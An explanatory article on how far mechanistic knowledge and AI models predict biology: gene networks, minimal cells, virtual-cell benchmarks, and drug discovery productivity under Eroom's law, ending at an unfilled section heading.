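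Other predictions from the fly's wiring still need to be tested in experiments. In *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, Seung (2024) inferred that six little-studied types of neuron detect the orientation of lines and edges. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* predicts that activity stays mostly within small independent groups of neurons, and says that researchers will have to stimulate neurons to find out how far signals spread. Simulations of the fly's body have so far relied less on its wiring. In 2025 Roman Vaxenburg and colleagues published a simulated fly that walks and flies realistically, but its controller was an artificial network trained to imitate real flies.

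### What the genome was expected to deliver

The Human Genome Project set out to read the roughly three billion bases of human DNA. Its leaders and a private competitor, Celera, announced a draft at the White House in June 2000. President Clinton said it would revolutionise the diagnosis, prevention and treatment of "most, if not all, human diseases". In a lecture published in 1999, Francis Collins, who led the American part of the project, imagined a 23-year-old man in 2010 whose doctor tests a handful of his genes and tells him his risk of several common diseases.

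At the time nobody knew how many genes humans had. Walter Gilbert had estimated about 100,000 by dividing the genome's length by a guess at the length of a typical gene. In 2000 the geneticist Ewan Birney started a betting pool on the number at Cold Spring Harbor. The bets ranged from about 26,000 to more than 150,000 and averaged roughly 60,000. The lowest bet won but was still too high. Humans have about 20,000 genes for proteins, almost the same number as *C. elegans*, although a human brain has some 86 billion neurons. Much of the difference between the two animals must therefore lie in how cells use their genes. Researchers cannot read this directly from the sequence, so many have tried to infer it from measurements of gene expression.

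Collins's imaginary patient depended on common diseases having a few influential variants. Some do, but most common traits turned out to involve thousands of variants with tiny effects. Height is the best-studied example. Geneticists predict it by adding up

height = average + Σ βᵢxᵢ

where xᵢ is the number of copies (0, 1 or 2) that a person has of variant i, and βᵢ is the average effect of a copy. In 2022 Loïc Yengo and colleagues reported results from 5.4 million people. They found 12,111 variants, which together accounted for about 40 per cent of the variance in height among people of European ancestry, and for considerably less in other groups.

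A variant carried on a fraction p of chromosomes, with an effect of β standard deviations per copy, contributes 2p(1 − p)β² to the variance. If 12,111 independent variants explain 40 per cent of the variance, each explains about 0.0033 per cent on average. With p = ½, β is then about 0.008 standard deviations, or roughly half a millimetre of height.

Such a sum can predict without explaining. Most of these variants lie outside the parts of genes that specify proteins, and it is often unclear which gene they affect. In 2007 geneticists linked variants inside a gene called FTO to obesity. Many researchers studied what FTO does, but in 2014 and 2015 others showed that the variants act at least partly on other genes, hundreds of thousands of base pairs away.

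The forecasts did best on rare diseases, many of which come from a fault in a single gene. A child has millions of differences from the standard human sequence, but only about 60 or 70 are new mutations that neither parent carries, and usually no more than one or two of these alter a protein. Comparing the child's DNA with the parents' can therefore narrow millions of differences to a few candidates. In 2023 a British study of more than 13,000 children with severe, undiagnosed developmental disorders reported a diagnosis for about 41 per cent of them. The doctors needed to find a broken part and to know of other patients with the same fault, but they did not need a model of how genes build a brain. Predicting heart disease, by contrast, requires knowing the combined effect of many parts that all work slightly differently.

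### A cell with as few parts as possible

Craig Venter, who had led Celera, founded an institute that tried to find out how few genes a cell needs. In 2010 its researchers put a synthetic copy of the genome of *Mycoplasma mycoides*, a bacterium that infects goats, into a related species and obtained a living cell. They then designed a minimal genome from what biologists knew about the bacterium's genes, but according to *Investigation of Genome Biology by Synthetic Genome Engineering*, it did not produce a viable cell.

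So they proceeded by trial and error. They disrupted genes at random by inserting pieces of DNA and checked which cells could still grow. This classed 240 genes as essential and 432 as dispensable, with 229 in between. But they could not just delete all the dispensable genes, because two genes may do the same job. The cell can then lose either one but not both, and disrupting one gene at a time does not reveal this.

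In 2016 the researchers reported that they had built a living cell, JCVI-syn3.0, with 473 genes. *Essential metabolism for a minimal cell* confirms that 149 of these, almost a third, had no specific known function at the time, and that biologists could not place 79 of the 149 in even a broad category.

The number has since fallen. *Data Incompleteness May form a Hard-to-Overcome Barrier to Decoding Life's Mechanism* describes a computational study that proposed functions for 66 of the 149, including 24 that may carry substances across the cell's membrane. JCVI-syn3.0 grew slowly and in irregular shapes, so researchers restored 19 genes to make a healthier version, JCVI-syn3A. In 2019, *Kinetic Modeling of the Genetic Information Processes in a Minimal Cell* listed 91 of this version's 452 protein-coding genes as having unclear functions. A later paper, *Minimal organism JCVI-syn3.0, an engineered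 derivative of Mycoplasma mycoides*, estimates that about 15 per cent of JCVI-syn3.0's genes, or some 65, have unknown functions, and predicts functions for a quarter of those. These counts use different definitions of "unknown", and a predicted function still needs an experiment to confirm it.

### Simulating a whole cell

In 2012 Jonathan Karr, Markus Covert and colleagues published the first simulation of a cell to include all of its known genes. They chose *Mycoplasma genitalium*, which has about 500 genes, wrote separate models for processes such as copying DNA and making proteins, and ran them together through a cell cycle. *Ten future challenges for synthetic biology* singles out the simulation's ability to predict the effects of deleting a gene. In 79 per cent of cases, it correctly predicted whether the cell would survive. However, experiments had found that about four-fifths of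 the species' protein-coding genes are essential, so predicting death every time would have been about as accurate.

JCVI-syn3A has since become the usual subject. In a 2025 preprint, Zane Thornburg, Zaida Luthey-Schulten and colleagues simulated its full cycle of roughly 100 minutes in three dimensions, including the copying of the chromosome and the division of the cell. Such models need a rate for every reaction, and researchers have measured many of these rates only in other species or not at all. Proteins of unknown function are a worse problem, because the simulation can include the resources the cell uses to make them but not what they do.

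Stevens, Grünewald and colleagues (2023), in *Molecular dynamics simulation of an entire cell*, propose to calculate the motion of all the cell's molecules from the forces between them, treating small groups of atoms as single beads. Modelers would then not need to supply rates for reactions in which molecules only meet and stick together, but beads of this kind cannot form or break chemical bonds. *Compartment‐guided assembly of large‐scale molecular models with Bentopy*, published in February 2026, describes an assembled starting arrangement with 7,193 proteins, 554 RNA structures and 34,693 smaller molecules. The model cell has half the diameter of the real one, and so about an eighth of its volume. Simulations of this kind typically cover microseconds, while one cell cycle lasts about six billion microseconds.

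## Inferring gene networks from large datasets

Testing every possible regulatory connection in a cell one by one would take far too long. *E. coli* has about 300 transcription factors and 4,500 genes, so there are more than a million possible pairs of regulator and target. In the late 1990s biologists began measuring the expression of thousands of genes at once, first with DNA microarrays (slides carrying pieces of DNA that bind matching RNA) and later by sequencing the RNA. Repeating this for many samples gives a table with a row for each gene and a column for each sample. Network inference is the attempt to work out from such a table which genes regulate which.

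### Four ways to score a connection

The simplest method is correlation, which gives a transcription factor and another gene a high score if their expression rises and falls together across the samples. It can miss strongly nonlinear relationships, such as when a gene is most active at intermediate levels of its regulator.

Mutual information can detect these as well. It measures how much knowing one gene's expression tells us about the other's:

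I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) log [p(x,y) / (p(x) p(y))]

where p(x,y) is the probability that the two genes have expression levels x and y in the same sample. It is zero if the genes vary independently. Both measures also give high scores to indirect connections. If A regulates B and B regulates C, then A and C will be related too. ARACNE, a method from Andrea Califano's laboratory at Columbia University, examines every triangle of related genes and deletes the weakest side. This is right for a chain, because the relationship between A and C cannot be stronger than either step between them. It is wrong for a feed-forward loop, in which all three connections are real.

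A regression tree predicts one gene's expression from all the transcription factors together, through a series of yes-or-no questions such as whether one factor is above a certain level. GENIE3, which Vân Anh Huynh-Thu and colleagues published in 2010, builds many trees for each gene from random samples of the data and ranks the transcription factors by how much they improve the predictions.

A Bayesian network represents all the genes at once, using a diagram of arrows between them and a rule for each gene that gives the probability of its expression level given the levels of its regulators. Researchers look for the diagram that best explains the data, but even ten genes have about 4 × 10¹⁸ possible diagrams, so with thousands of genes the search is far from complete. A standard Bayesian network also cannot contain loops, so it cannot represent feedback such as the permease's effect on the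 lac operon.

### Why observation is not enough

Consider three genes. In the chain A → B → C, A raises the expression of B, which raises that of C. In the fork A ← B → C, B raises the expression of both A and C. If the relationships are straight lines with independent noise, the correlations in both cases satisfy

r(A,C) = r(A,B) × r(B,C)

So if the correlation is 0.8 between A and B and 0.5 between B and C, it is 0.4 between A and C in both the chain and the fork.

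A more sophisticated statistic would not help. In the chain, the probability of any combination of expression levels is

p(A) p(B|A) p(C|B)

where p(B|A) is the probability of B's level given A's. But p(A) p(B|A) and p(B) p(A|B) are both the probability of A's and B's levels occurring together, so we can swap them and get

p(B) p(A|B) p(C|B)

which is the formula for the fork. Unless researchers make further assumptions about the form of the relationships, any set of observations that fits one diagram fits the other equally well, however many samples it contains.

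Knocking down B, which means reducing its expression artificially, distinguishes the chain from the fork, because C falls in both but A falls only in the fork. Knocking down A also works, because it lowers B and C in the chain but neither in the fork. Sometimes biologists need no experiment because they already know that A is not a transcription factor and so is unlikely to regulate B directly.

A variable missing from the table causes a different problem. Lactose changes the lac repressor's shape, not its amount, so the RNA for β-galactosidase rises steeply while the RNA for the repressor stays about the same. Methods that rely only on joint changes in RNA cannot detect this connection, although it is among the best understood in biology.

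### The DREAM5 contest

Researchers developed dozens of inference methods and usually tested them on different data. In 2006 Gustavo Stolovitzky, Don Monroe and Califano started DREAM, a series of contests in which everyone gets the same data and the organisers withhold the answers. In the fifth contest, in 2010, entrants received four tables of gene expression and a list of transcription factors, and submitted a ranked list of connections for each table. *TIGRESS*, which describes one of the methods entered, reports that entrants learned only afterwards that one table came from a simulated network and others from *E. coli* and yeast.

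Daniel Marbach and colleagues published the results in 2012. Of the 35 methods they compared, GENIE3 had the best overall score. The probability that it ranked a real connection above a pair with no known connection was about 0.82 on the simulated network, 0.62 on *E. coli* and 0.52 on yeast. Guessing would score 0.5. The real networks used for scoring were incomplete, so some apparent errors may have been undiscovered connections, but the yeast result is still close to guessing. One likely reason is that yeast, like other organisms whose cells have a nucleus, controls many transcription factors by modifying the proteins, which measurements of their RNA don't detect.

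Marbach and colleagues also pooled the methods by averaging the rank each gave a connection. The pooled list came first on the simulated network, third on *E. coli* and sixth on yeast, whereas individual methods that did well on one network often did badly on another. Different kinds of method tend to make different mistakes. For example, correlation and mutual information recovered feed-forward loops better but were more prone to add false shortcuts to chains. *Data- and knowledge-based modeling of gene regulatory networks*, a review of the field, reports that pooling worked well in several DREAM contests and that including poor entries did little harm. Vignes, Vandel and colleagues (2011) won a separate DREAM5 contest, on data that combined gene expression with genetic differences between individuals, by pooling Bayesian networks with two kinds of regression, as described in *Gene Regulatory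 Network Reconstruction Using Bayesian Networks, the Dantzig Selector, the Lasso*.

Marbach and colleagues used the pooled results to draw up a network of about 1,700 connections in *E. coli*, roughly half of which they expected to be real. They tested 53 previously unreported connections and found experimental support for 23, or 43 per cent. This is far better than chance, since only about one possible pair in a hundred is a real connection. A biologist could use such a list to choose experiments, but not as a wiring diagram. *ComHub* reanalyses the contest entries to estimate only how many genes each transcription factor regulates. Even on this easier task, the correlation between the pooled predictions and the known networks was 0.71 for the simulated data and 0.38 for *E. coli*.

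### Knocking down genes on a large scale

Perturb-seq, introduced in 2016, lets researchers intervene on many genes in one experiment. In the most common version, they add a mixture of guide RNAs to a dish of cells, so that most cells receive one guide. Each guide leads a disabled form of the protein Cas9 to a particular gene, where it blocks transcription. The researchers then sequence the RNA of each cell to learn which gene they knocked down and how the other genes responded. *Predicting transcriptional outcomes of novel multigene perturbations with GEARS* (2023) uses two Perturb-seq screens with 1,092 and 1,543 perturbations, each covering more than 170,000 cells.

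With these data, researchers can distinguish a chain from a fork, but they still have to infer which connections make up the network. If knocking down A reduces C, A may act on C directly or only through B. To find out, researchers have to intervene on B as well or make assumptions about how effects combine.

Many modellers have therefore stopped trying to infer the gene network and instead train neural networks to predict the outcome of a perturbation. One such model, GEARS, did better in its developers' tests than a method that first inferred a gene network and then traced the effects of a knockdown through it. More ambitious projects aim to build a "virtual cell", a model that can predict how any type of cell will respond to any change. Several start from a foundation model, a large neural network trained on general data (here, the gene expression of millions of cells) and then adapted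 to particular tasks.

### Simple baselines

*Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, 2025) compared five foundation models and two other neural networks, including GEARS, with much simpler methods. The first test used data from an experiment that raised the expression of 100 genes individually and 124 pairs of genes together. The models learned from the results for all the single genes and half the pairs, then predicted the results for the remaining pairs.

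The simple method for pairs was to add up the separate effects:

predicted expression = y(A) + y(B) − y(0)

Here y(A) and y(B) are the logarithms of a gene's expression after raising A or B alone, and y(0) is the logarithm of its expression in untreated cells. So if raising A doubles the gene's expression and raising B triples it, the formula predicts that raising both will increase it sixfold. The formula uses no data on pairs, yet every neural network made substantially larger errors.

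Addition is a strong baseline because most effects do add up. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues examined 124,000 combinations of a gene pair and a measured gene, and found a clear departure from the sum in only 5,035, or 4 per cent. None of the neural networks identified these cases better than a method that always predicted no change from untreated cells, although a model that captured how the cell works should have an advantage there. The networks rarely predicted that two genes would reinforce each other, and those predictions were even more rarely correct.

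The second test was to predict the effect of perturbing a gene that the model had never seen perturbed. The simple methods were to predict each gene's average expression across the training perturbations, or to use a linear model,

Y ≈ G W Pᵀ + b

in which Y is the table of expression, with a row for each measured gene and a column for each perturbation. G describes each measured gene by ten numbers, P describes each perturbation by another ten, W says how the two sets combine, and b contains the averages. No neural network consistently beat either method.

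Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues asked the developers of the neural networks to check their code, so careless use of the models is a less likely explanation. They acknowledge that they used only four datasets, but other groups have reached similar conclusions. *Systema* found that averages performed comparably to three well-known models across ten datasets. *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness* (Wong, Hill and Moccia, 2025), by researchers at Pfizer, also reports a simple method that beat the best neural networks.

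One version of the linear model consistently beat all the others. It took P, the description of the perturbations, from a screen in a different type of cell. Descriptions of genes that foundation models had learned from millions of undisturbed cells helped much less. The example of the chain and the fork would lead us to expect this, since more observations are a poor substitute for interventions.

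### The dispute over metrics

Defenders of the neural networks reply that the usual metrics favour averages. Many perturbations change cells in similar ways, so a model can have a small error without predicting anything specific to the perturbed gene. *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, a 2026 review, cites several newer benchmarks in which foundation models do better on some metrics, and concludes that "the jury is still out". It advises choosing a metric that suits the intended use. Someone looking for a drug target may care about the few genes that respond most, rather than the average error across thousands.

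But changing the metric also changes what modellers can exploit. In 2025 the Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation in California, held a contest in which entrants predicted the effects of knocking down genes in human embryonic stem cells. *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up* describes the contest's three metrics. The first was the average error, on which almost all entries did worse than simply predicting the average. The second measured how well a model identified the genes that changed, and the third measured whether its predictions for different knockdowns could be told apart. Entrants found they could improve the third score by exaggerating all their predictions. The contest did not penalise entries for doing worse than the average on the first metric, so the exaggeration did not count against them.

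More than 1,200 teams submitted results. The winners, from the company BioMap Research, combined a foundation model with plain statistics, such as how often each gene had changed in earlier knockdowns. They reported that purely AI-based approaches had not consistently beaten statistical baselines on two of the three metrics.

### The results of 2026

The Arc Institute's second contest used six metrics and a harder task. Entrants had to predict the effects of knockdowns in cell types for which they had only measurements of undisturbed cells (Arc Institute, *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge*, 2026). Biologists often want to know about cells they cannot easily experiment on, such as rare types or diseased cells that do not survive in a dish.

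DeepTech's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026) reports that the genetics company Illumina won with a score of 0.44, well ahead of the runner-up's 0.33. Almost all of the 300 genes had already been knocked down in other cell types, and the leading teams started from those results and adjusted them to the new cells. Even the third-place team, whose foundation model was trained on more than 37 million cells, combined the model's output with results from earlier experiments.

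Illumina credits its success to a new algorithm and its own collection of perturbation experiments in more than 200 cell lines. The contest does not show how much each contributed. The runners-up, two independent researchers, had no laboratory and used no foundation model. They spent much of their effort making 222 public datasets from 128 studies comparable.

According to DeepTech, the Arc Institute analyzed the entries and found two common faults. First, the models predicted overly similar responses in different types of cell. When researchers knocked down the same gene in two types, the measured responses had a similarity of 0.55, while the ten best models in the preliminary round predicted 0.77 to 0.89. Noise may account for part of this gap, because two noisy measurements resemble each other less than the underlying responses do. Second, the models predicted too many changes. A knockdown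 typically altered 22 to 44 genes significantly, but Illumina's model typically predicted about 500. Even if these included every gene that changed, fewer than one in ten of the predictions would be correct. David Burke, an adviser to the Arc Institute, said that the models do not yet add much to a measurement from another type of cell.

*Predicting Transcriptional Responses to Diverse Perturbations with CellGemma* (Wang, Mahmoudieh and colleagues, 2026) followed in December with a more favourable result. It presents a language model from Google DeepMind and the University of Pennsylvania, trained on 564 million cell profiles and then on experiments with 15,905 perturbations, including drugs as well as knockdowns. The model's main innovation is to predict how a response differs from the average, so relearning the average brings no benefit.

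Repeated experiments do not agree perfectly, which limits how well any model can predict the next one. In 32 tests, CellGemma achieved 49 per cent of this limit, compared with 33 per cent for predicting the average response and 31 per cent for the best earlier model that covered a similar range. It still did poorly on some datasets. For the stem cells from the 2025 contest, the correlation between predicted and measured changes was 0.16, compared with 0.11 for predicting the average response. CellGemma's developers ran these tests themselves, and earlier models also beat their competitors when their own developers tested them.

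Wang and colleagues also used CellGemma to choose experiments. They wanted thyroid cancer cells to display more of the protein GPNMB, which engineered immune cells can recognise. The model ranked 15,000 compounds. In laboratory tests of compounds absent from its training data, some increased GPNMB and helped the immune cells kill the cancer cells, though the effects differed between cell lines. A model used this way can be wrong about most compounds and still be useful if its top choices include more successes than a list chosen by other means.

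### What limits prediction

Biologists have tried only a tiny fraction of the possible interventions. The roughly 20,000 human protein-coding genes form about 200 million pairs, and the effect of intervening on a pair may differ in every cell type. If the effect of most pairs is the sum of their single-gene effects, nobody needs to test all the pairs, but that sum cannot predict the exceptions. In October 2026 a group of public and private funders announced $1.8 billion for data, computing and new measurement technology. Biohub's *International, cross-sector collaboration commits nearly $2 billion to build foundational data* (2026) says that the programme will measure responses to interventions in many more cell types and conditions.

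More experiments of the same kind will not remove the noise in each cell's measurements. Cellular Intelligence, a company whose co-founder Allon Klein helped to lead a study of the problem, says that many current methods capture fewer than half of a cell's RNA molecules. If a method captures each molecule with a probability of one-half, it will miss a gene in a quarter of the cells that have two of the gene's RNA molecules. Averaging over many cells gives a good estimate of the gene's mean expression, but does not show whether all the cells responded slightly or a few responded strongly.

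Even a perfect count of RNA would leave out the shape, location and chemical modification of proteins. Two cells with the same RNA can therefore respond differently to the same knockdown. Some of the apparent effect of cell type may come from these unmeasured differences, and researchers would have to measure the proteins to find out how much.

Califano, who helped start the DREAM contests and now directs Biohub's New York branch, expects AI to revolutionise biology. But in Infobae's *Qué son las células virtuales y por qué generan optimismo* (2026), he warns of a huge amount of exaggeration and overpromising about what it can do.

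## Drug discovery since 1950: more knowledge, fewer drugs per dollar

Many of the people who build virtual cells hope to find drugs with them. *When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) lists several earlier advances that gave the drug industry reason for similar hope. In the 1980s and 1990s, new methods increased the number of drug-like molecules a chemist could make in a year perhaps 800-fold. DNA sequencing has become over a billion times faster since the 1970s, and calculating a protein's structure from X-ray data takes less than a thousandth of the labour it took fifty years earlier.

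Meanwhile, new drugs became far more expensive. In 2012 Jack Scannell, a neuroscientist who had become an investment analyst, and his colleagues counted the new drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved each year. They divided this number by the industry's spending on research and development, adjusted for inflation. The result had halved about every nine years since 1950. They called this Eroom's law, which is Moore's law backwards, after the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. As a formula, the number of drugs per billion dollars in year t is

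D(t) = D(1950) × 2^(−(t − 1950)/9)

The number of drugs produced per dollar of research halved about every nine years from 1950 to 2010. That is about 6.7 halvings, so a dollar spent in 2010 produced roughly a hundredth as many drugs as a dollar spent in 1950.

Scannell, in *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D*, says that new drug approvals fluctuated between 20 and 30 a year until about 2010, while spending per drug kept rising. Most of the money goes to candidates that fail. Estimates of the current cost per drug depend on which companies' data they use. *Rewiring Drug Research and Development through Human Data-Driven Discovery (HD3)* cites a median of $985 million, from public data on 63 drugs made mostly by small and medium-sized companies, and a mean of about $2.8 billion, from the confidential records of ten large ones.

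### Four proposed causes

Scannell and his colleagues proposed four causes, which he revisits in *A Conversation with Jack Scannell*, an interview with Lubroth. They called the first the "better than the Beatles" problem. A new drug has to compete with all the earlier ones, including the cheap copies, known as generics, that other companies can sell once a patent expires. Generics made up about a third of US prescriptions in 1994 and now make up more than 90 per cent. An effective new pill for high blood pressure that would have sold well in 1960 may have no market today.

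The second cause was the cautious regulator. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects, the US Congress required companies to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe. Later scandals led to further requirements, and regulators rarely relaxed the old ones. Scannell would now rename this cause, because the caution reflects what society expects. Few people would want to return to the 1950s, when researchers treated many patients as "experimental material".

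The third was a habit of throwing money at problems. Drug research was so profitable until about 2000 that companies could keep adding staff and projects. The fourth was a bias towards basic research and brute force. Scannell meant that the industry overestimated how much molecular biology and the rapid testing of huge collections of compounds would improve a molecule's odds of working in people.

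Only the fourth cause concerns the value of knowing mechanisms. Molecular biology could therefore have helped a great deal, and Eroom's law would still hold if the other three causes raised costs by more than molecular biology lowered them.

### Targets and phenotypes

In target-based discovery, researchers first choose a target, usually a protein they believe contributes to a disease. They produce the protein, test a large collection of compounds to see which bind to it or change its activity, and modify the best ones. They then try the modified compounds in cells, animals and finally people.

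In phenotypic discovery, researchers start by looking for compounds that have a desired effect on a living system's phenotype (its observable characteristics), such as killing a bacterium or lowering a rat's blood pressure. They do not need to know which protein a compound acts on, and may find out only decades later. Biologists still argue about how metformin, a common diabetes drug, works.

Much successful work fell between the two. In the 1960s James Black developed beta-blockers, which treat angina by blocking receptors for adrenaline. He had a target in mind, but nobody had isolated such a receptor, and pharmacologists inferred its existence from how different tissues responded to different compounds. Scannell recalls that one of the tests used a piece of beating guinea-pig heart. When Black's team later developed drugs against stomach acid, they tested some compounds in live animals,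 where they could measure acid production, side effects and the compound's fate in the body at once. Each round was slow and covered few compounds. Early target-based projects were much faster, but they often selected for strong binding first and ended up with molecules whose other faults were too serious to correct.

### Where first-in-class drugs came from

Several researchers have traced the origins of approved drugs to find out which approach works better. Swinney and Anthony (2011), in *How were new medicines discovered?*, examined 259 drugs that the FDA approved between 1999 and 2008. Of these, 75 were first-in-class, meaning they worked through a new molecular mechanism. Fifty of the 75 were small molecules, and the other 25 were biologics, which are large molecules such as antibodies. Of the small molecules, 28 came from phenotypic screening and 17 from target-based work, according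 to Project Syndicate's *Old Methods for New Drugs*.

Eder, Sedrani and Wiesmann, in *The discovery of first‑in‑class drugs*, suspected that target-based discovery was too recent to have shown its full effect by 2008. They extended the period to 2013 and reached the opposite conclusion, finding that 78 of 113 first-in-class drugs were target-based. Sadri (2023), in *Is Target-Based Drug Discovery Efficient?*, reviewed about 32,000 articles and patents going back 150 years and concluded that only 9.4 per cent of all approved small-molecule drugs were target-based.

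| Count | Drugs included | Share from target-based discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Swinney and Anthony | First-in-class small molecules, 1999–2008 | 34% |
| Eder and colleagues | First-in-class small molecules, 1999–2013 | A little under 60% |
| Eder and colleagues | First-in-class small molecules and biologics, 1999–2013 | 69% |
| Sadri | All approved small molecules | 9.4% |

Biologics explain part of the disagreement. Researchers nearly always design an antibody against a known protein, so including biologics raises the target-based share. The definition of phenotypic screening also matters. Eder and colleagues used the term only for testing large numbers of compounds, mostly chosen at random, in a living system, and counted just eight drugs discovered that way. They put another 25 in a separate class because their discoverers had started from a compound with known effects. Swinney and Anthony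 used a broader definition.

Sadri's figure is low partly because it includes drugs from before anyone could isolate a target. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the target-based share in Sadri's data has grown but has never overtaken the phenotypic share in any year, as the chemist and blogger Derek Lowe notes in a passage quoted in *Types is Types* (2023). Lowe gives the total as 123 target-based drugs out of 1,144, or nearly 11 per cent, which does not quite match Sadri's abstract. Sadri also argues that even drugs found through a target may owe some of their benefit to other proteins they bind.

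None of these studies can establish which approach is more efficient, because they count only successes. Companies seldom publish a full list of the projects they abandon. If they had run ten times as many target-based projects as phenotypic ones, the phenotypic projects would have had the higher success rate even on Eder and colleagues' figures.

### Why a slightly better test can beat a much faster one

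Scannell and Bosley think the choice between targets and phenotypes matters less than how well a laboratory test predicts what happens in patients. They call this the test's predictive validity and measure it as a correlation, ρ. A test with ρ = 1 would rank candidate drugs exactly as trials in patients would, and a test with ρ = 0 would be useless.

Let Y be a candidate's score in the test and R its performance in patients, both measured in standard deviations from the average. Scannell and Bosley assume that Y and R follow normal (bell-shaped) distributions. The candidates with a particular score y then have an average performance of ρy, with a standard deviation of √(1 − ρ²). If a drug needs a performance of at least r to succeed, the chance that such a candidate succeeds is

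P = 1 − Φ((r − ρy) / √(1 − ρ²))

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z.

Suppose that one candidate in 100 is good enough, so r is 2.33. A company screens 10,000 compounds and picks one with a score that only one compound in 10,000 reaches, which makes y about 3.72. The company could try to improve its chances by screening more compounds or by using a better test:

| Compounds screened | ρ | Chance that the chosen candidate works |
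|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.3 | 10% |
| 100,000 | 0.3 | 14% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.3 | 17% |
| 10,000 | 0.4 | 18% |

Raising the correlation by 0.1 thus helps slightly more than screening a hundred times as many compounds. This is because most compounds that score high on a poor test do so for reasons specific to that test, and a larger search finds more of them.

Scannell and Bosley also compared one good test with several mediocre ones in a row. In their example, one candidate in ten is good, and each test on its own would accept the top tenth of the original candidates. With a single test at a correlation of 0.9, a company screens 14 candidates for every good one it finds. With two tests at 0.7 it screens 33, and with three at 0.6 it screens 70. The single test also lets through a smaller proportion of bad candidates. Adding a second test can make decisions worse if its results agree closely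 with the first test's results but only weakly with results in patients.

Screening more compounds helps a lot when good candidates are extremely rare and the test is already good, so faster screening is not always a worse investment than a better test. The exact numbers depend on the assumed distributions, though Scannell and Bosley got mostly similar results with other distributions.

They suggest that the industry stopped using its best tests because those tests had succeeded. Infected animals were good guides to which antibiotics would cure people, so researchers found effective antibiotics, which became cheap generics and left little reason to look for more. Research moved on to diseases such as advanced Alzheimer's, for which the animal models are poor. The resulting decline in average predictive validity could have cancelled out large gains in speed. This is still a hypothesis, because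 nobody knows how much predictive validity has fallen. Measuring it precisely for any one test would require giving people many drug candidates, including those that did badly on the test.

Companies also have little incentive to build better tests. They can patent a new molecule, but once an early trial shows that blocking a certain protein helps patients, competitors can make their own drugs against that protein without having paid for the test that identified it.

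### Cases where the mechanism led to a drug

The best-known success of target-based discovery is imatinib, a drug for chronic myeloid leukaemia. In nearly all patients with this disease, two chromosomes have exchanged pieces, joining parts of two genes, BCR and ABL. The fused gene produces an enzyme that is always active and makes white blood cells multiply. Chemists developed the drug to block this enzyme, and the FDA approved it in 2001. In the main trial, 89 per cent of the patients who started on imatinib were alive five years later.

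Treatments for cystic fibrosis took longer to develop. In 1989 a group that included Francis Collins, later a leader of the Human Genome Project, found the gene responsible. The gene encodes a channel that lets chloride out of cells, and without a working channel, thick mucus builds up in the lungs. Regulators approved ivacaftor, which helps one faulty version of the channel to open, in 2012, but it suited only about one patient in twenty. A combination of three drugs that treats the most common mutation followed in 2019, thirty years after the gene was found. Researchers found ivacaftor by testing compounds on living cells and measuring whether the channel worked, which was in effect a phenotypic screen designed around the known mechanism.

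Both diseases have a simple genetic cause, but genetics helps with other diseases too. Minikel, Painter and colleagues examined 29,476 pairings of a drug target with a disease in *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success* (2024). They counted a pairing as genetically supported if variants of the target's gene were associated with that disease or a very similar one. Supported pairings were 2.6 times as likely to get from the first clinical trials to the market. The ratio rose to 3.7 when the evidence came from diseases caused by a single gene.

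The size of a variant's effect made no clear difference. Statins lower cholesterol a great deal, even though common variants in the gene for the enzyme they block change it only slightly. Confidence about which gene a variant acts on did matter, and research on FTO and obesity had gone wrong on that question.

Most of this genetic evidence appeared after the drug projects had begun, so successful drugs may have prompted geneticists to study their targets more closely. King, Davis and Degner (2019), in *Are drug targets with genetic support twice as likely to be approved?*, found that evidence from single-gene diseases also predicted later successes. *Genetic factors associated with reasons for clinical trial stoppage* reports that trials that stopped early were less likely to have genetic support.

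These ratios apply to targets that companies had already chosen to pursue in trials. If an unsupported project has a 10 per cent chance of success, a supported one has a 26 per cent chance and still fails about three times in four. A gene picked from a list of associations is far less likely to yield a drug. For type 2 diabetes, Minikel and colleagues found that 4 of 19 genes with single-gene evidence were targets of marketed drugs, compared with only 2 of 645 genes newly associated with the disease since 2020.

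### Since 2010

The decline described by Eroom's law stopped around 2010. In 2020, Michael Ringel, Scannell and colleagues reported a modest recovery. Approvals per year have roughly doubled, and the FDA approved 238 new drugs from 2021 to 2025, or about 48 a year. Part of the recovery came from drugs for rare diseases and genetically defined groups of patients, where researchers can more easily match a laboratory model to the fault in the patient. This shift has reduced the number of eligible patients per new drug.

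Scannell told Lubroth that the trend since 2010 has been flat rather than rising. He also thinks the industry's returns on research have probably been below the cost of capital in recent years. The consultancy Deloitte estimated in 2025 that twenty large companies could expect a return of 5.9 per cent on their late-stage drugs, but only 3.8 per cent without the new drugs for obesity and diabetes.

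Results from drugs developed with AI are mixed so far. Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose a target for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs, and to design a molecule against it, rentosertib. In a trial of 71 patients published in 2025, those on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more after 12 weeks, while those on a placebo lost 20 millilitres. Each group had only about 18 patients, so a larger trial is needed to confirm the result. Recursion uses software to compare images of treated cells. In May 2025 it dropped REC-994, a candidate drug for a disorder of blood vessels in the brain, when longer-term data did not confirm the early signs of benefit.

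Zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill that chemists designed with the help of physics simulations and machine learning, got further. In December 2025 the drug company Takeda announced that the pill had beaten a placebo in two large late-stage trials. The software helped with the chemistry, but people already had good reason to believe that blocking the pill's target, an enzyme called TYK2, would work. Genetic evidence supported this, and the FDA had approved another company's TYK2 drug in 2022.

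This fits with what Scannell expects, which is that AI will help most with chemistry, which was not the main bottleneck. He told Lubroth that training AI on poor biological models "simply increases the number of wrong answers you can generate per second", but he is enthusiastic about companies that first build realistic tests and then use AI to run more of them.

### How far knowing the mechanism helps

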